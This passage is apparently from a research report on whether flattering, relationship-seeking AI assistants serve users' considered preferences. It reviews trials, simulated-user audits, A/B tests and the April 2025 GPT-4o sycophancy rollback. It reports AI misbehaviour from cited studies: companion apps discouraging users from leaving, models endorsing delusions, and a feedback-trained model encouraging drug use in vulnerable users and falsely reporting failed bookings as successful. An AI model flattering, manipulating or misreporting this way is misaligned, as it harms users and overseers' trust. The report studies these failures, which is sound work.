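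The studies also used different measures. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every session, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling connected and believing that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. Memory is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the affirming assistants kept no memory between sessions and people still felt increasingly understood. A trial that varied affirmation and relationship-seeking independently, and asked both sets of questions, could explain it. Until then, developers should not assume that flattery loses its appeal just because claimed feelings do.

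### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial in which people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the 981 people who remained, these conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

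An average over 981 people can obscure effects on a few heavy users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also examined more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional signals.

A later analysis of the same trial did find a change in preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, compared whom participants wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after the 28 days. The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The rise depended on the assigned topic:

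| Assigned topic | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A general rise in enthusiasm for AI would have affected all three groups, so the table suggests that having personal conversations made people more willing to have more of them. But the groups differed before the trial by more than random assignment would usually produce in groups of this size. One possible reason is selective drop-out. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled entered the analysis, and those who disliked confiding in AI may have been more likely to leave the personal condition. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

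The trial also varied the topic, not how much the assistant flattered people. Participants whose assistant more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards, but people who share more problems also receive more validation. A developer therefore can't tell from this trial whether a less validating assistant would have changed preferences less.

Preferences can also change after a single conversation. In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned partners at random. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had originally asked for a human also came to rate the AI's emotional support as highly as people who had asked for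 the AI rated it at the start. They may simply have found it better than they expected.

### Telling habituation, learning and created wants apart

That result shows why a change in preference after exposure may not be a want that the product created. Three processes can change what people choose. In habituation, the café owner enjoys praise less after hearing so much of it. In learning, the owner finds out something about the assistant, such as that it also praised plans that failed. In a created want, using the assistant changes the owner's tastes in ways that learning doesn't explain. A preference based on learning is closer to a considered preference, so the developer should give it more weight than one the product created.

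The developer can start by randomly assigning new users to a flattering or a plain version for four weeks. At the start and end, every user chooses between the two versions' answers to a new problem without knowing which version wrote which. In an invented example, half of each group chooses the flattering answer at the start, and at the end 60% of the flattering group and 45% of the plain group do. Four weeks of flattery, compared with four weeks of plain answers, would then have raised the share choosing flattery by 15 percentage points. Neither long trial offered such a choice, because each participant rated only the version they had been using.

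To find out what lies behind the 15 points, the developer needs a break and a group that receives information without the exposure. The three processes predict different results:

| Process | During the four weeks | After a two-week break | When plain-version users learn the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Flattery pleases less | Its appeal recovers | Their choices do not change |
| Learning | Choices move either way | The change remains | Their choices change in the same direction |
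| Created want | Choices move towards flattery | The change may remain or fade | Their choices do not change |

If plain-version users are told how the praised plans turned out, and their choices shift as much as they did after four weeks of flattery, learning is enough to explain the shift. If their choices shift less, a created want becomes more likely. The test is imperfect because some things are hard to learn from a summary, such as how it feels to have an encouraging assistant on a bad day. The processes can also occur together, and habituation can then hide a created want in the final figures.

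In a crossover trial, each participant uses both versions for two weeks each, in random order. Participants can then choose from experience, which brings their answer closer to a considered preference. If people who had flattery first like it more at the end than people who had it second, the early exposure may have had a lasting effect, though habituation and fresher memories also affect the comparison. Removing flattery may not undo the effects of introducing it, since switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the effects of switching it on.

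A follow-up after a trial shows whether people keep using an assistant once nobody pays them to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among those who answered a follow-up four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. A companion chatbot is therefore not necessarily more habit-forming than word games. People who say they intend to seek AI companionship may also end up using it little, though this comparison doesn't test whether a more flattering chatbot would keep more of its users.

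### Drop-out, pay and unequal comparisons

People drop out of long trials, and those who leave probably like the assistant less than those who stay. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who began reached the final session. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations. Neither team found that drop-out rates differed detectably between versions, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each version. The problem is greater in longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion service, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

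Paying participants keeps bored ones in a trial, which helps researchers measure liking. But it makes wanting harder to measure, because turning up every day is weak evidence that a paid participant wants to use the assistant. Payment also fixes how much participants use it, and someone who talks to an assistant for ten minutes each weekday may react quite differently from someone who talks to it for three hours every night.

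Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned doses within each study, but they did not randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week study. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have been more interested in AI to begin with. This could help explain why people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session.

The evidence does not settle whether repeated exposure is needed to create demand for companionship. Relationship-seeking raised that demand after four weeks of use but had no detectable effect a month after a single session. The four-week group answered on their last day with the model, while the single-session group had gone about a month without it, so the difference could come from the number of sessions or from how recent they were. To separate the two, researchers would have to question the four-week group again after a month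 without the model.

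## Auditing deployed assistants with scripted and simulated users

The long trials tested assistants that researchers had modified or that a company had helped them study. Outsiders studying a deployed assistant usually lack that access, but they can open an account and talk to it. They can adapt the counterfactual bots that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube by controlling what the account says.

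### Branching a conversation

The auditor needs a real conversation that grew more intense, which a user might donate. Several new accounts send the user's opening messages, so that every conversation starts the same way. One account then keeps sending the real user's messages. Another sends neutral replies written in advance, such as "OK, what else should I think about?" A third pushes back, for example with "Please keep this practical." A judge scores the emotional intensity of each assistant reply without knowing which account received it.

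In the invented example below, a café owner's conversation lasts ten turns (a turn is one message and one reply), and the branches separate after turn 4. Scores run from 1 to 10.

| Branch | Turns 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user's messages | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Neutral replies | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Pushback | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

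Intensity rises by 5 points between turn 4 and turn 10 with the real messages and by 2 with neutral replies, so the assistant is partly leading the escalation. The other 3 points depend on the owner's messages. The auditor would have concluded that the owner was leading if intensity had stayed at 3 in the neutral branch, and that the assistant was leading if it had reached 8 there too. This assistant backs off when the user objects, but a lonely user may never object.

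The assistant has already read four of the owner's messages when the branches separate, so a remark in one of them may still be causing the rise under neutral replies. The auditor can test this with an extra account that stays neutral from the first turn. "What else?" may also sound like encouragement, so the auditor should try several neutral wordings. Replies also vary by chance, so the auditor should run each branch many times and compare the averages.

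A fixed script, like any replayed chat, fits the conversation less well with every turn. For example, the owner may thank the assistant for a slogan it didn't write. Many auditors therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays a character and answers whatever the assistant says. It follows the same instructions in every conversation, like the characters that Morosini and colleagues ran on X.

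Simulated users given the same instructions can still say different things to different models. If a newer model is less warm, the simulated user will probably become less warm too, and the measured difference between the models will include both changes. A script is better for isolating the assistant's direct response, while a simulated user can better show how a whole conversation would develop.

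### Who leads and who follows

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used a design close to the branched one. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated user, each combining a vulnerability, such as mania or insecure attachment, with an aim, such as getting reassurance. A judge model rated how concerning each reply was on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose as conversations went on and were lower for simulated healthy users with the same aims.

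The researchers then found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, and changed a single message. In one experiment, they rewrote the preceding user message to be calmer and had the chatbot reply again. The new reply was less concerning than a fresh reply to the original message. They used a fresh reply for comparison because they had selected bad replies, and a second attempt at a bad reply tends to be milder even when nothing else changes.

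In the other experiment, they replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference lasted for all five turns they followed. The judge read the calmer history along with each new reply, which may have inflated the difference a little. Still, the two experiments together suggest that both the user's latest message and the chatbot's own earlier replies influence what it writes next.

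These audits don't establish whether the user or the assistant usually leads, because the simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) helps with this by including control users. In its 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, some simulated users increasingly treated the assistant as human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. Control users had the same biographies but did not escalate. On a 0-to-3 scale of how far the assistant encouraged the bond, the control conversations averaged 0.29. When users escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models scored 0.24 to 0.85 points higher than with control users, while two Claude models showed no detectable increase.

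Users did most of the leading in this audit, but the models differed in how readily they followed. Under the same pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's acceptance of human qualities rose by 0.34 points per turn, whereas acceptance stayed flat for GPT-5 and both Claude models. A developer who finds that users are leading still has to ask whether the assistant should go along with them.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the judge. A second judge put the control average at 1.21 and gave a different result for 10 of the 24 comparisons between a single kind of escalation and the control. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any increase.

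### The same messages on older and newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real messages from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Moore and colleagues gave each model a conversation up to a certain user message, scored its reply, and then moved on to the next message in the original conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which describes the logs, reports that talk of a relationship was associated with extremely long conversations.

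GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 50.3% of replies, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, so newer models did not always do better.

The figure was 86.2% in the original conversations, although GPT-4o had written most of those replies too, so the same model seemed to have improved by 36 points in the rerun. Moore and colleagues had selected the conversations because they contained harmful behaviour, so a rerun would look better even if the model hadn't changed. The original product may also have had instructions or memory that the rerun lacked. Anyone who tests a new model on transcripts selected this way should therefore rerun the old model as well and compare the two reruns. Here that comparison shows a drop of about 35 points, whereas comparing the new model with the original transcripts would show a drop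 of 71.

Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. An audit that starts with no earlier messages and stops after ten turns would not detect this increase.

### The app, the API and silent updates

Auditors usually reach a model through its programming interface (API), because that is easy to automate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API gives the same results as the ChatGPT website. They wrote 14 opening messages on topics such as conspiracy theories, signs of mania and homemade science, and a simulated user continued each conversation for 20 turns. They ran every opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website,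 research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. Two people graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as escalation and sycophancy, and helpful ones, such as pushback.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as on the website and referred users to outside help only about a fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website than through the API, but the gap was smaller. An auditor therefore can't predict how the product will behave for users by adjusting API results by a fixed amount.

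On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. An average over 20 turns would hide this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone whose state is getting worse.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with results from August for the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. GPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in testing methods probably doesn't explain the reversal. With only 14 conversations per version, small differences mean little, but a reversal of this size is hard to attribute to chance.

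Auditors can watch for unannounced updates to an assistant by rerunning and scoring a few fixed conversations throughout an audit. If the scores jump, auditors should not pool results from before and after the jump. Testing on the same days helps when comparing two models.

### Adding memory

Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they could not test memory, which many products now have. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students. They asked five models about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the writer in 30% of replies. Adding a memory profile that summarised a student's chats raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for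 GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with knowing the user, since unrelated conversations raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. An auditor should therefore include an account whose memory contains a stranger's chats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a similar comparison by combining matched or mismatched user profiles with personal or analytical conversation histories. Jain and colleagues also wrote their own memory profiles, and commercial products may store and use memories differently. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also reports that they may increase sycophancy.

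Memory can affect warmth and agreement differently. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports that nine models generally validated users' emotions more when they had a description of the user. With that description, they also challenged the user's framing of the problem more when giving personal advice, but in debates they became more open to the user's position. The researchers tested one model over ten rounds of debate, and it gave up its position more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience.

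Suppose the auditor of the café owner's assistant repeats all three branches on an older and a newer model. Half the accounts have memory switched on and contain a month of the owner's earlier chats. The table gives invented figures for the change in intensity from turn 4 to turn 10.

| Branch | Older model, memory off | Older model, memory on | Newer model, memory off | Newer model, memory on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
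| Real user's messages | +5 | +6 | +3 | +5 |
| Neutral replies | +2 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Pushback | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The update seems to have stopped the assistant from leading when memory is off. With memory on, intensity again rises by 2 points under neutral replies, which an auditor using only fresh accounts would miss. It is less clear who is leading when memory is on, because the assistant may be responding to something the owner wrote three weeks earlier.

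### Replies to goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful place to test an assistant because the user has just said what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six companion apps, 200 times each, and announce after four exchanges that it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies discouraged the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some accused the user of leaving too soon, and others hinted at something worth staying for. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never discouraged the user from leaving.

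The simulated user had done nothing to invite these replies, so the apps initiated the behaviour. Users' tastes may still have played a part, because on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be popular because they are possessive.

In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and randomly received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the plain goodbye.

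People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people expected to enjoy continuing no more than those who got a plain goodbye (about 57 in both groups). In the first experiment, anger also led people to write more. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people had replied to a manipulative message, they said again that they wanted to leave. Training on message counts would therefore reward an assistant for delaying people who want to leave.

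Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to keep talking than someone with a real reason to leave. Complaints might not expose the problem either. When 1,137 other adults read the replies, they found the "one more thing" reply more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to stop using the app. A reply begging the user not to leave put them off considerably.

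### Signs that the simulated user is at fault

The goodbye audit needed only a few casual messages from its simulated user. Longer audits demand more of the simulated user, and language models tend to play users who are nicer than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated user were polite, compared with 15.3% of real people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *VERA-MH*, where early simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely and wrote several paragraphs at a time. In an audit of flattery, such gratitude could draw extra warmth from the assistant.

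A simulated user can also be too compliant. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, one agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital.

Stronger instructions can hide differences between assistants. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that when researchers told simulated users that the conversation would end in frustration, about 75–78% became frustrated with each of four assistants, roughly six times the human rate. When the researchers specified only low patience, frustration ranged from 9.8% with an empathetic assistant to 38.6% with a dry, wordy one. If every assistant gets the same score, the auditor should suspect that the script determined the outcome.

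In pilot tests for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users given only a character description either turned hostile at once or stayed flat, so the researchers scripted how their emotions would build. Scripting makes the conversation more believable, but it means the auditor can't use the user's rising emotion as evidence of how people behave.

Auditors can check for such problems by comparing simulated messages with real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares them on 19 features, including message length and how often users push back or express emotion. When the researchers tuned simulated users to match real people on these features, they passed for human in 80.4% of blind judgments, nearly twice the rate for standard simulated users.

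Conversations in an audit can be believable but unrepresentative of real use. Clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues as clearly artificial, but that rating doesn't measure how common such users are. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real people on coding and writing tasks and found that the simulated users missed much of the range of real behaviour.

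Audits of harm usually include many rare users on purpose. Belli and colleagues created 100 characters, 90 of whom have some risk of suicide. OpenAI has reported that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT, about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 40% of users at risk and 2% of everyone else (invented figures). It would fail 36% of the conversations in such an audit but only about 2% of those with the general public. This mix of characters is sensible for finding dangerous failures, but auditors have to reweight the results to estimate how often users encounter them.

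The model that plays the user may also bias results towards models from its own family. Singh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as both the simulated user and the main judge, and the Claude models performed best. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for this bias by retesting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still below the next-best chatbot's 3.0. But that chatbot had been tested only with the original auditor, and a fair comparison would test both with GPT-5.

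### No preferences of its own

Even a realistic sock puppet has no preferences, so an auditor can use it to estimate how an assistant responds, but not how often users would choose that response (C). In the ten-turn example, the assistant's intensity rose by 2 points when the replies were neutral. A real café owner might have liked the added warmth or found it cloying, but the account would have sent the same messages in either case.

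Replaying a real person's messages doesn't solve this, because people don't always write what they feel. In the goodbye experiment, 43% of the people who kept writing were polite to a chatbot that had just tried to stop them from leaving.

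## Reading evidence from live products

Unlike sock puppet accounts, the users of a live product have preferences, and a developer can observe millions of these users. But the developer records only their ratings, return visits and complaints, which all depend on more than what users want.

Companies usually compare versions with an A/B test, in which they give a random group of users the new version and leave another group on the current one. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference in return visits is an effect of the version, but it may have nothing to do with the assistant's manner. In tests on the companion app Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster assistant could get more return visits even if people disliked its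 praise. The test also compares the two versions only with each other, so it doesn't measure how far either is from what users would choose.

Ratings can also mislead because few people give them, and those who do may not represent the rest. Suppose 100,000 café owners receive a flattering answer (all figures invented). The 30,000 who like it click thumbs-up 2% of the time, and the 70,000 who would have preferred candour click thumbs-down 0.5% of the time. The developer sees 600 thumbs-ups and 350 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 63% for an answer that 70% of people did not want. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias. If a new version makes pleased users more likely to click, its approval rate can rise even though it pleases no more people.

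### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it released the GPT-4o update it soon had to withdraw. Within days, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

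Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

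Four OpenAI employees told The New York Times that users in the A/B test had preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). According to the report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. After the release, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

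Hill and Valentino-DeVries plausibly conclude that users liked flattery too much, but the A/B test compared whole updates. Users may have come back for the improved memory or better answers and put up with the praise. The angry reaction after the release is also inconclusive, since the most vocal users may differ from the average user. People may also enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, or notice a pattern only when others post examples.

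The choice of comparison also hid part of the problem. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included the March one, had made the model too sycophantic. An A/B test against the March version would therefore have included its flattery in the baseline and measured only what the April update added.

### Protests when GPT-4o was replaced

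In August 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model to GPT-5, which was less validating. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They called the new model cold and robotic, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users protested again in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February.

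People protested the loss of GPT-4o for several reasons, so the protests don't prove that users want a flattering assistant. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other people had built their work around GPT-4o's quirks or resented losing a tool they had paid for. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15.3% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, and 14.9% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o. Some complaints were about the new version's ability, including one comment quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) that describes it as struggling with reasoning.

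The protests are weak evidence about the average user. After the change, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Fewer than one in twenty of them, posting once each, could have produced all 57,000 posts while everyone else was indifferent. The change may have affected more people than that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. But the same message described the strongest competition the company had ever faced, which could also have slowed growth.

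The protests are better evidence about attached users. Their distress shows that they wanted to keep GPT-4o, but not that they would have wanted such a bond before they had one. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues described earlier, people randomly assigned a more relationship-seeking version were sadder to lose the model, so grief over a model can be partly an effect of its design. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, it could collect better evidence than the posts by counting how many of those users switched back and how long they stayed.

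### Training on what users reward

Since the April update contained several changes, experiments that vary only the reward are better evidence of how user feedback affects a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one on Meta's AI assistant. Users can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this reward had. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

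| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rewarded versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users therefore rewarded a warmer tone, at least in those conversations. But a 28% increase on such a low base is only 280 more hearts per million messages, and it doesn't show what the people who never click would prefer. The helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments, fell as hearts increased.

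The smaller gain, 9.7%, is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. Because one user can leave many hearts, the real margin of error is wider than the calculated one, and the gain only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance.

The goodbyes are a clear case of training rewarding behaviour that users didn't want. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes to users who didn't intend to leave. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

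Chai's researchers had earlier used a different signal and got the opposite result. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on users' behaviour and used these models to pick the best of four candidate replies. Three of the reward models predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, or both. The researchers assigned new users to each system for 30 days and compared them with users of a chatbot that had no reward model.

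| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. In the table, the system that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account that people can stay longer without getting more of what they want. Star ratings were a poor guide on Chai because 84.3% of rated messages got the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no detectable difference to conversation length.

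Return visits can also mislead. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not match a company's real goal, but it proposes time spent instead, which is no closer to considered preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests of every model update that measure both how many people use a chatbot and how much they use it. The second figure covers only people who used the chatbot at all, so, like an approval rating, it can rise simply because less keen users leave. Developers therefore need to read the two figures together.

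Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model acted as a therapist, and some users told it about urges such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to act on these urges, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving sound advice to nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests were no higher than before training. An A/B test that reported only averages would show slightly better ratings and no sign of a problem.

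Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, using another model to identify them. In a booking task where the model had learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded, this stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking. The researchers simulated feedback that a model could exploit, so the results do not show how often this happens in real products. Han and colleagues found milder effects in the later experiment at Meta, but they broke down their results by type of conversation, not by type of user, and could have missed harm concentrated in a small group.

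### How often real conversations turn sycophantic

Two studies by Anthropic give an idea of how common sycophancy is. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to assess about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

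Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback helps to explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, but at these rates, the extra six points of pushback would add only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9). Pushback may have a stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or Claude may be too ready to believe one side of a quarrel even without pushback. The difference between 18% and 9% may also be partly due to the measure, because the grader checked whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that check only if someone challenges it.

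Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included such pushback. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, but Anthropic notes that much else changed between the models, so it cannot say how much the new training data contributed.

The other study, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, and rarely tested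 whether it was true.

Users therefore do ask for validation, but someone who wanted an honest answer would also ask a question such as "am I wrong?" Users rated these conversations favourably at the time, but ratings were well below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it. Some had sent messages Claude drafted, then returned to say the words didn't sound like them. These cases probably understate how often users felt regret, because the researchers could detect it only when people came back to the same conversation to express it.

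The researchers also checked whether a reward model used in training would reproduce users' approval of disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. This preference model was therefore less favourable to them than users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in open models was already present before the preference stage, so user feedback is not its only possible source.

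### Complaints and workarounds

People who complain about sycophancy have noticed it, unlike many users who have a thumbs button. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour were about as common (9.96% of the discussion) as negative ones (9.46%). Users who valued it were often dealing with trauma or low self-esteem, or had little support from other people.

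These percentages are rough. The researchers searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and judged feelings by counting emotional words, which easily misreads sarcasm. Their search would also miss people who enjoyed an assistant's praise without thinking of it as flattery. Users can also misremember how a particular version behaved. One user recalled GPT-4o as objective in April and overly agreeable after May, although the withdrawn update came out in April.

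Workarounds are better evidence of what individuals want. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Writing such instructions takes effort, and people who keep them have experienced both styles, so their choice is closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up is. A developer could count how many users add these instructions and how many later remove them. Users who never add them aren't necessarily content, because many people never open the settings.

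### Separating the changes and asking again later

OpenAI tested its April changes individually and then released them together. A developer can detect harmful combinations of two changes by randomly assigning users to receive neither, either one alone, or both. This invented example for the café assistant shows the share of replies that flatter in each group.

| | Without thumbs reward | With thumbs reward |
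|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 30% | 34% |
| New memory | 32% | 48% |

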